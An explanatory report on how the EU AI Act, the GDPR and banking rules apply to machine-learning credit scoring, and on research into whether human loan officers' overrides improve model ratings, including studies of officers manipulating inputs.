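Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which carry extra duties. One entry covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud. Models that rate only companies fall outside this entry. Sole traders are natural persons, however, so a bank cannot assume its small-business model is exempt.

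Having a person take the final decision does not exempt a scoring system from high-risk classification. Article 6(3) exempts some systems listed in Annex III, such as those that only prepare a human assessment. But it never exempts a system that profiles people, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) points out. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, as a consumer credit score does.

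Recital 58 of the Act states that systems provided for by EU law to calculate banks' capital requirements "should not be considered to be high-risk". A recital explains a law but cannot override its articles, and Annex III exempts only fraud detection. The European Commission therefore interprets the recital narrowly in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

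| What the bank intends the system to do | Treatment in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Calculate capital for consumer loans, and nothing else | Not high-risk |
| Score applicants and calculate capital | High-risk, even if capital is the main purpose |
| Score applicants, using the output of a separate capital system | The scoring system is high-risk; the capital system is not |
| Monitor existing loans for internal prudential purposes only | Not high-risk |
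| Set prices only, using a score from another system | Not high-risk |

A bank therefore has reason to claim that it has two systems. Under the draft, whether it does is decided case by case, by assessing the components, objectives, inputs and outputs. A bank that ran the same boosted trees under two names would have a weak case for calling them separate systems.

The draft is not binding, and the consultation on it closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The EBA has not planned separate rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions between the Act and banking law and no immediate need for new guidelines.

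The duties for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new date is fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

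A scoring system that a bank already uses on that date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The Commission's draft would draw on the IRB approach's definition of a material change to determine which changes are significant. The EBA has proposed to treat fewer changes as material, which could also keep some older systems outside those rules for longer.

It is also unclear how simple a model can be and still count as AI. Singh and colleagues noted in November 2025 that nobody had settled whether the Act covers logistic regression. It much more clearly covers boosted trees.

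### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the company that uses it. A bank that scores applicants with its own model is both the provider and the deployer.

The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In proportion to the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

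- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies in its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Under Article 26, the deployer must give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it.

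A bank could refuse thousands of loans automatically, without anyone looking at each application, and still comply with Article 14, provided that trained staff monitored the results and could intervene. Article 14 also provides for staff to stop the system. The rules on overrides have no close equivalent, because they deal with one borrower at a time. If a faulty data feed makes the model refuse every applicant from one region, someone has to switch off automatic refusals and send the applications to staff, rather than override each refusal separately.

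The 13 banks in the ECB's workshops told supervisors that people could intervene in high-risk decisions when necessary, and that the banks aimed for more human validation where the risk was higher. The banks' own descriptions do not show how often staff changed a decision.

### The indirect effect on capital models

The EBA wrote its 2023 report while the AI Act was still a proposal. It argued that the high-risk category should cover only systems that assess people when they apply for a loan, so the Act would not apply directly to capital models. But it expected a substantial indirect effect through the use test, which requires a bank's ratings to play an essential role in credit approval. One could read the use test as requiring a single rating for each borrower, in which case a bank that changed its lending score would have to make the same change in its capital model.

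For example, a bank might remove postcodes from its lending score because they are a proxy for ethnic origin. It would then have to remove them from the capital model too, or justify and document the difference. Removing them from the capital model might make the PDs less accurate, but keeping them would give the bank two risk assessments of the same borrower, and lending staff would no longer use the rating that determines capital.

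The EBA compared the proposed Act with banking law and found that most of the Act's requirements either matched those in banking law or would be met by complying with it. Many of the rest were administrative, such as keeping technical documents for ten years. The EBA expected the largest effect from requirements that could change how a model performs, including bias testing and human oversight to protect fundamental rights.

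It argued that a well-functioning model does not breach anyone's rights just by treating people differently according to their credit risk. This is convincing where the risks really differ. But the model in the earlier example was accurate for the grade as a whole and wrong by a factor of three for 500 people in it, so an average free of statistical bias does not show whether the bank has treated each group fairly.

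Under the Commission's draft, the use test alone does not make a capital system high-risk, which confirms part of the EBA's view. But the draft applies the Act directly to any capital system that also scores applicants. The indirect effect therefore matters mainly for banks that keep separate systems for capital and applicant scoring.

### When a score becomes a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to consumer scoring. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan is a standard example. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so applicants do not have to invoke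 it.

There are three exceptions. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate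 Across Sectors*.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under Article 22, and the lender could not do so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* sets out this reasoning.

A bank that uses its own model does not have that gap, because the same company produces the score and refuses the loan. The judgment still makes it risky for the bank to rely on an officer who merely confirms the score. The Court did not set a percentage for "almost all cases", and a high rate of agreement does not show whether the officer reviewed the applications properly. An officer who rejects 990 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores may have examined every application carefully or may not have examined any of them.

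The bank therefore needs evidence of what the officer does. In joint guidelines last revised in 2018, European data protection authorities expect meaningful involvement by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who handles 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so the bank would struggle to show that the officer reviews anything beyond the score.

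Calculating capital does not normally affect the borrower, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover it. Article 22 may apply if the bank uses a borrower's new rating to cut their credit limit automatically. A monthly score used only internally can therefore become part of a decision about a person without any change to the model.

### What the applicant can have explained

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, but the credit agency invoked trade secrecy.

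The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

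The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as "without the two late payments, the bank would have approved the loan". A chart of Shapley values does not provide this, because an input's share of the score can differ from the effect of changing that input. A sound explanation for officers reviewing a rating may therefore not be useful to the applicant.

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers significant decisions that rely on the system's output, even if a person made the final decision, but only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

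### One score for a loan and its capital

Suppose someone applies for a €10,000 consumer loan. A boosted-tree model puts the applicant in a grade with a PD of 6%, and the bank automatically refuses any applicant whose PD is above 5%. If the bank made the loan, the same grade would determine the capital requirement.

The credit risk system is high-risk under the Commission's draft AI Act, and the refusal of credit is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Four groups of people need the power to intervene.

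| Who | On what grounds | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and validators | Poor data, implausible drivers, wrong PDs, larger errors for some groups than for others | The bank's depositors and all applicants |
| Staff who oversee the system under Article 14 | Anomalies, malfunctions, or a case in which the score is misleading | Applicants |
| Reviewer of contested decisions under Article 22 | Wrong data, facts the applicant supplies, or a poor reason for the refusal | This applicant |
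| Independent approver of ratings | Relevant information that the model does not capture well | Depositors, through an accurate capital requirement |

The capital rules are of little help to this applicant, because a refusal leaves no loan and so no capital requirement to correct. If a bank gave override powers only to the people who approve ratings for existing loans, it would have nobody to review the refusal.

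One person could do both the second and the third job. Combining the third and fourth is harder, because whoever finally approves a rating must have no part in making loans, while the reviewer must be able to change a lending decision. The reviewer can therefore grant the loan but only propose a new rating to the independent approver. Article 14 allows this, because the person in charge may disregard a score without replacing it.

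### Contesting a decision when overrides are rare

The ECB expects banks to override machine-learning ratings only in exceptional cases, but any applicant may contest an automatic refusal. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, widens this conflict. It gives consumers a right to human intervention, including an explanation and a review, whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer takes part in the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages.

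An applicant contests the bank's decision, while an override changes a rating, so the two can coexist. The reviewer has several ways to correct a bad decision.

If late payments in a person's record belong to someone else with the same name, the reviewer has the record corrected and the model rerun. This correction does not count as an override.

The data may instead be correct but incomplete. Suppose the applicant paid two bills late because a former employer, now bankrupt, had stopped paying wages, and the applicant has since found a secure job. The reviewer could grant the loan as an exception to the lending policy and leave the PD at 6%. If the model has no information about the bankruptcy or the new job, the reviewer could also propose overriding the PD to, say, 3%.

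The choice between a PD of 6% and one of 3% hardly affects the bank's capital requirement. With an LGD of 50%, the formula for consumer loans gives about €600 at 6% and about €560 at 3%. The choice matters more to the applicant, since a bank that bases its interest rates on PDs would charge more at 6%. A reviewer who accepts that the risk is lower should therefore look at the interest rate as well as the refusal.

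Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 20,000, and 1,000 people contest the refusal. Reviewers correct the data in 300 cases, grant 150 exceptions, obtain 50 overrides and confirm the other 500 refusals. Half of the people who contested a refusal got a different result or a corrected record, but the bank overrode only 0.05% of all ratings.

Exceptions have limits too. A bank that often makes lending decisions that contradict its own ratings will struggle to pass the use test, and lenders are not allowed to grant consumer credit to people who are unlikely to repay it. A bank should also not decide individual cases by a target for overrides. If the target is 50 and the 51st applicant has evidence as good as the first 50 did, that person still has the right to contest the decision, and the bank cannot dismiss the challenge because it has met its target.

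Validators can also use reviewers' records to find problems that calibration tests miss. If 60 of the 300 corrections involve people with the same surname as another customer, the bank should fix how it matches records. If members of one ethnic group win their reviews far more often than others, validators have a reason to test the model's errors for that whole group, including the many applicants who never complained.

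## Evidence on whether people correct models well

The rules on overrides, on oversight of high-risk AI and on contested loan decisions all rest on the belief that a person can improve on a model's result. For a credit officer who overrides a rating, that belief has four premises:

- The officer has relevant information that the model lacks.
- The officer can recognise when the model is wrong.
- The officer has reason to act on that information honestly.
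- The officer has the time and authority to act.

An override is likely to help only if all four premises hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in 41%. Researchers have tested the premises mainly in consumer and business lending, using models that range from simple scorecards to neural networks. Their results apply only indirectly to machine-learning models used to set a bank's capital requirements.

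### Information outside the model

Large US banks seem to know things about companies that the accounts do not show. Claessens, Ongena and Wang (2025), in *If You Don't Know Me by Now*, studied more than 3.4 million quarterly observations of loans to unlisted companies between 2012 and 2021. They used a regression to predict each bank's internal rating from figures such as the company's size, profit and debt, and treated the unexplained part of the rating as the bank's private information. Loans were more likely to be 90 days overdue a year later if the bank had rated the company worse than predicted, and less likely if it had rated the company better. Results were similar when they compared different banks' loans to the same company.

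The regression was a weak benchmark, though. It accounted for only about 13% of the variation in ratings, which had a standard deviation of 1.03, against 0.96 for the unexplained part. Boosted trees with several hundred inputs might predict much of the rest. Claessens and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained part also reflects differences between the banks' own rating models, so not all of it comes from loan officers' judgment. An officer who knows more than a model can still rate a company less accurately. The same paper cites research on two Swedish banks that included valuable private information in their ratings but made poor use of credit bureau data, apparently because officers gave their own information too much weight.

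If managers rely on information that nobody else has, their ratings should be hard for a machine to predict. *Managers versus Machines* tested this on 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large US bank from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard gave each customer a preliminary rating from 1 to 15, and a manager who did not sell loans set the final one. A random forest reproduced just under 96% of the final ratings, even though the managers often departed from the scorecard. Of the ratings that the scorecard had put in grade 9, for example, they left 7,671 unchanged, moved 3,133 to grade 10 or 11, and moved 1,304 to grade 7 or 8.

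The managers' adjustments were therefore quite regular, and a bank could build many of them into its model. The managers may still have added something, because the forest's inputs included the scorecard's rating and staff assessments of each company's management and market outlook. Its predictions therefore relied partly on human judgement. Removing the qualitative and categorical inputs lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that the financial figures already reflected most of the information in those inputs. The average customer also appears more than eight times in the data. If the training and test data included ratings of the same customer, some of the forest's accuracy may have come from identifying individual companies.

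The study does not show whether the managers or the forest rated companies correctly. It leaves out defaults, partly because the data contain only 359. The 4% of ratings that the forest failed to reproduce, roughly 1,500 across the whole dataset, may include the cases in which a manager knew something nobody had recorded.

A more direct test compares outcomes for lenders who can act on what they know with outcomes for lenders who cannot. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports such an experiment with 428 suppliers that sold to business customers on credit. A credit information company scored the customers with a neural network and recommended a credit line for each. In December 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received an on-screen slider for adjusting the recommendations and were told to use their expertise and private information.

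Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among customers of the suppliers with the slider. These customers' scores from a separate credit agency also improved by two to three points more, on a scale of 100. The suppliers with the slider did better than the others only among private companies without social media accounts.

This supports the information premise in cases where a model has little data. It also suggests that the human advantage shrinks as models take in more data. Suppliers were more likely to have written comments about the customers for whom they deviated most from the recommendation. A bank could now feed such comments to a model.

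The slider made results worse for customers that many suppliers competed for. Suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so they may have accepted more risk to win sales. That can be sensible for a supplier, but a capital rating is supposed to measure only risk. The experiment was too short to show much about defaults, and the suppliers were adjusting credit lines rather than estimates of the probability of default (PD).

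### Recognising errors

An officer with extra information still has to decide which ratings to change. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 ratings are seriously wrong. If the officer corrects 30 of them but also changes 5% of the 960 sound ones, 48 of the 78 overrides are mistakes.

Automation bias can lead people to accept a model's wrong results, while algorithm aversion can lead them to reject good ones. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the research on these two tendencies as quite contradictory. Some of this research suggests that people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe.

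Gaudeul and colleagues tested both tendencies in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. For the lending half, members of the public had earlier played a game in which they borrowed 100 units of play money, saw it grow to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers trained random forests to predict who would repay well. Each banker then chose one borrower from each of twelve pairs and earned what one of the chosen borrowers had repaid.

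About a third of the participants worked without advice. Another third had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a model that did not. The screen also showed how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, as estimated with the LIME technique.

Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. But even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Participants who received advice earned no more than those who didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

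The advice did influence people, however. The model that used gender and nationality favoured men and Germans, and its users' choices shifted against women and Italians. These users followed it as readily as others followed the fairer model, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants picked up the models' bias even though they relied on the models too little to benefit from their accuracy. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

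The participants saw only characteristics that the models could also use, so they had no private information. In that respect they resembled an officer who second-guesses a boosted-tree model using data it already contains. The result provides little evidence about an officer who has just learned of a lawsuit that is missing from the model's data. Everyone who received advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment could not test whether explanations improved their choices.

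Experience with real loans does not guarantee better judgement. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in US car lending that compared human underwriters with an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady.

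HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The car-loan experiment doesn't refute this, because it compared people with an algorithm and did not test whether they could improve on the algorithm's decisions. The gap between the two was also wider at thresholds where the staff's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, so some of it may come from motives rather than skill.

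### Pay, targets and changed inputs

Staff can change ratings even at a bank that forbids overrides. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made to a large European bank between 2008 and 2010. The bank used a conventional scorecard that relied only on factual data, and automatically rejected anyone rated below a cut-off. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the data and score the applicant again. Their bonus, which could reach a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the borrowers repaid.

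In one case, a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900 applied for a €4,000 loan and received a rating one grade below the cut-off. The loan officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. Finally, the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

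Default rates suggest that officers who scored applicants repeatedly were not making honest corrections. Among loans in the last acceptable grade, 12.15% of those that officers had scored more than twice defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those scored once or twice. The difference was significant only in that grade, where extra attempts could turn a rejection into a loan. When the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, the extra attempts and the difference in defaults both moved to the new cut-off. It is easier to leave out debts or costs than to invent income, and default rates were also higher when officers had reduced the recorded debts or costs or had rescored an applicant quickly.

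The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so its formal override rate would have been zero even though officers were effectively overriding inputs. The earlier attempts were kept in one risk management system that few officers knew about and risk managers rarely used. A bank with a boosted-tree model therefore needs to log every rerun. The log is also needed because a dishonest officer can use an explanation of which inputs matter most to choose which figure to change.

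Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) report in the later version of their study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, that manipulation was widespread and lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Poorly performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year.

Pay can also worsen lending decisions where officers have more discretion. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a company moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Loan originations rose by 31% and default rates by 28%. EU rules stop staff on such pay from approving ratings, but not from supplying the data used to produce them.

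### What a second reviewer changes

Banks usually respond to this problem by requiring someone else to approve the rating. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) examined this practice at six Swiss regional banks that shared a tool for rating small businesses. The tool combined a company's accounts with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on topics such as management quality. The loan officer could override the result. A credit officer had to approve the proposed rating in 78% of the 10,568 cases, and the loan officer made the final decision in the rest.

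Loan officers proposed ratings about 0.2 notches better when someone else had to approve them. This is equivalent to raising one company in five by one notch. The credit officers seem to have expected this, because they lowered the proposals by an average of 0.12 notches. Taken at face value, these averages mean that review removed a little over half of the inflation it caused.

The credit officers reversed about one in six overrides, the most visible changes, but rarely corrected ratings that loan officers had raised through generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers inflated their ratings mainly through these answers. A reviewer who sees only a list of overrides will miss this inflation, so banks should also compare how different loan officers answer the same questions. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that requiring approval made the ratings more informative.

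Brown and colleagues used observational data, and some of the banks required approval for almost every rating while others required it for almost none. Other differences between the banks could therefore explain part of the result. Only one bank had many ratings both with and without required approval. After Brown and colleagues controlled for the loan officers' experience and gender, the estimated inflation at that bank was about 0.09 notches, too small to distinguish from chance.

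Review may work better where loan officers have less discretion. Brown and colleagues cite a study of mortgage lending in which involving risk managers did reduce credit risk. They suggest that small-business lending is different because loan officers have much more discretion and may hold more information that a reviewer cannot check.

### Time and authority

Some lenders are not allowed to act on their own views about their borrowers. Before Costello and colleagues introduced the slider, some suppliers had to follow the recommended credit line, and others needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. In the first month with the slider, 99% of the suppliers that had it increased their average departure from the recommendation by more than a fifth.

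Giving people more authority seems to improve their judgement when responsibility comes with it. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority over lending decisions. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that internal ratings at the bank they studied then predicted loan outcomes better. They attribute this to a stronger incentive for officers to gather information. These were human ratings, so the finding is about judgement in general rather than how well people correct a model.

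Officers may not override a model even when they have the formal authority to do so. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues invited 13 of the participants to interviews and workshops. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and said they received too little feedback to judge whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. A list of permitted reasons for overrides provides that guidance, but feedback on a PD takes a year.

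There is little direct evidence on how time pressure affects people's ability to correct models. Banks assured the ECB in its workshops that staff could intervene, but this does not show whether staff had time to do so properly. In Berg, Puri and Rocholl's data, the officers who rescored hastily were manipulating inputs, so their haste is not evidence of how a heavy workload affects an honest reviewer. A bank could test this effect by planting errors in a sample of files, giving some randomly chosen officers half the usual caseload, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

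### Poor reviewers or badly designed jobs?

Supporters of human review can reply that many of these failures come from how lenders designed the job. A bank should expect such failures if it pays officers for volume, gives them no legitimate way to record what they know, and keeps no visible trace of changed data. The main studies of people working with a model differ widely in these respects.

| Study | Model | Did staff know more than the model? | What their pay rewarded |
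|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Consumer scorecard | Possibly, but they could enter only standard data | Loan volume and terms |
| Brown and colleagues | Small-business rating tool | Probably | Lending volume, directly or through appraisals |
| Costello and colleagues | Neural network | Probably, about obscure customers | Unknown to the researchers |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, lending half | Random forest | No | Repayment by the chosen borrower |

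A well-designed override role would need staff who have private information and whose pay rewards accuracy, but staff did not clearly have both in any of the four cases. The suppliers with the slider probably came closest, and their result was also the most favourable.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers at a Chinese lender who made the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, such as impressions of a business that are hard to express in numbers, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. The lender had switched from officers' decisions to AI-only decisions in 2021, then gave officers the final say again in mid-2023, according to a presentation of the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*.

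ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes the other study, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. This fits the interviewees' request for guidance. Rewarding officers for loan quality may also help, since Brown and colleagues cite an experiment in which such rewards led officers to screen borrowers more carefully and reduced credit risk.

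The reply has limits, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had money at stake, were free to choose and saw explanations, yet still gained nothing from good advice. Better incentives would not have given them information they did not have. It is also too easy to find a flaw in the job after every bad result, so a bank that believes in its override process should say beforehand what improvement it expects and what result would change its mind.

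Overrides also have to be compared with adding officers' most common reasons for overriding to the model. Officers would then override only for facts too rare or unusual to become a regular input, such as a founder's sudden illness. The premise that officers have information the model lacks is most plausible in these cases, but they are also the hardest to study because there are so few of them.

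A bank could test its override process by randomly assigning some officers to receive clearer guidance on when to override, or regular reports on how their past overrides turned out. Every officer would keep the same power to change a rating, so the bank would not have to ignore relevant information about any borrower.
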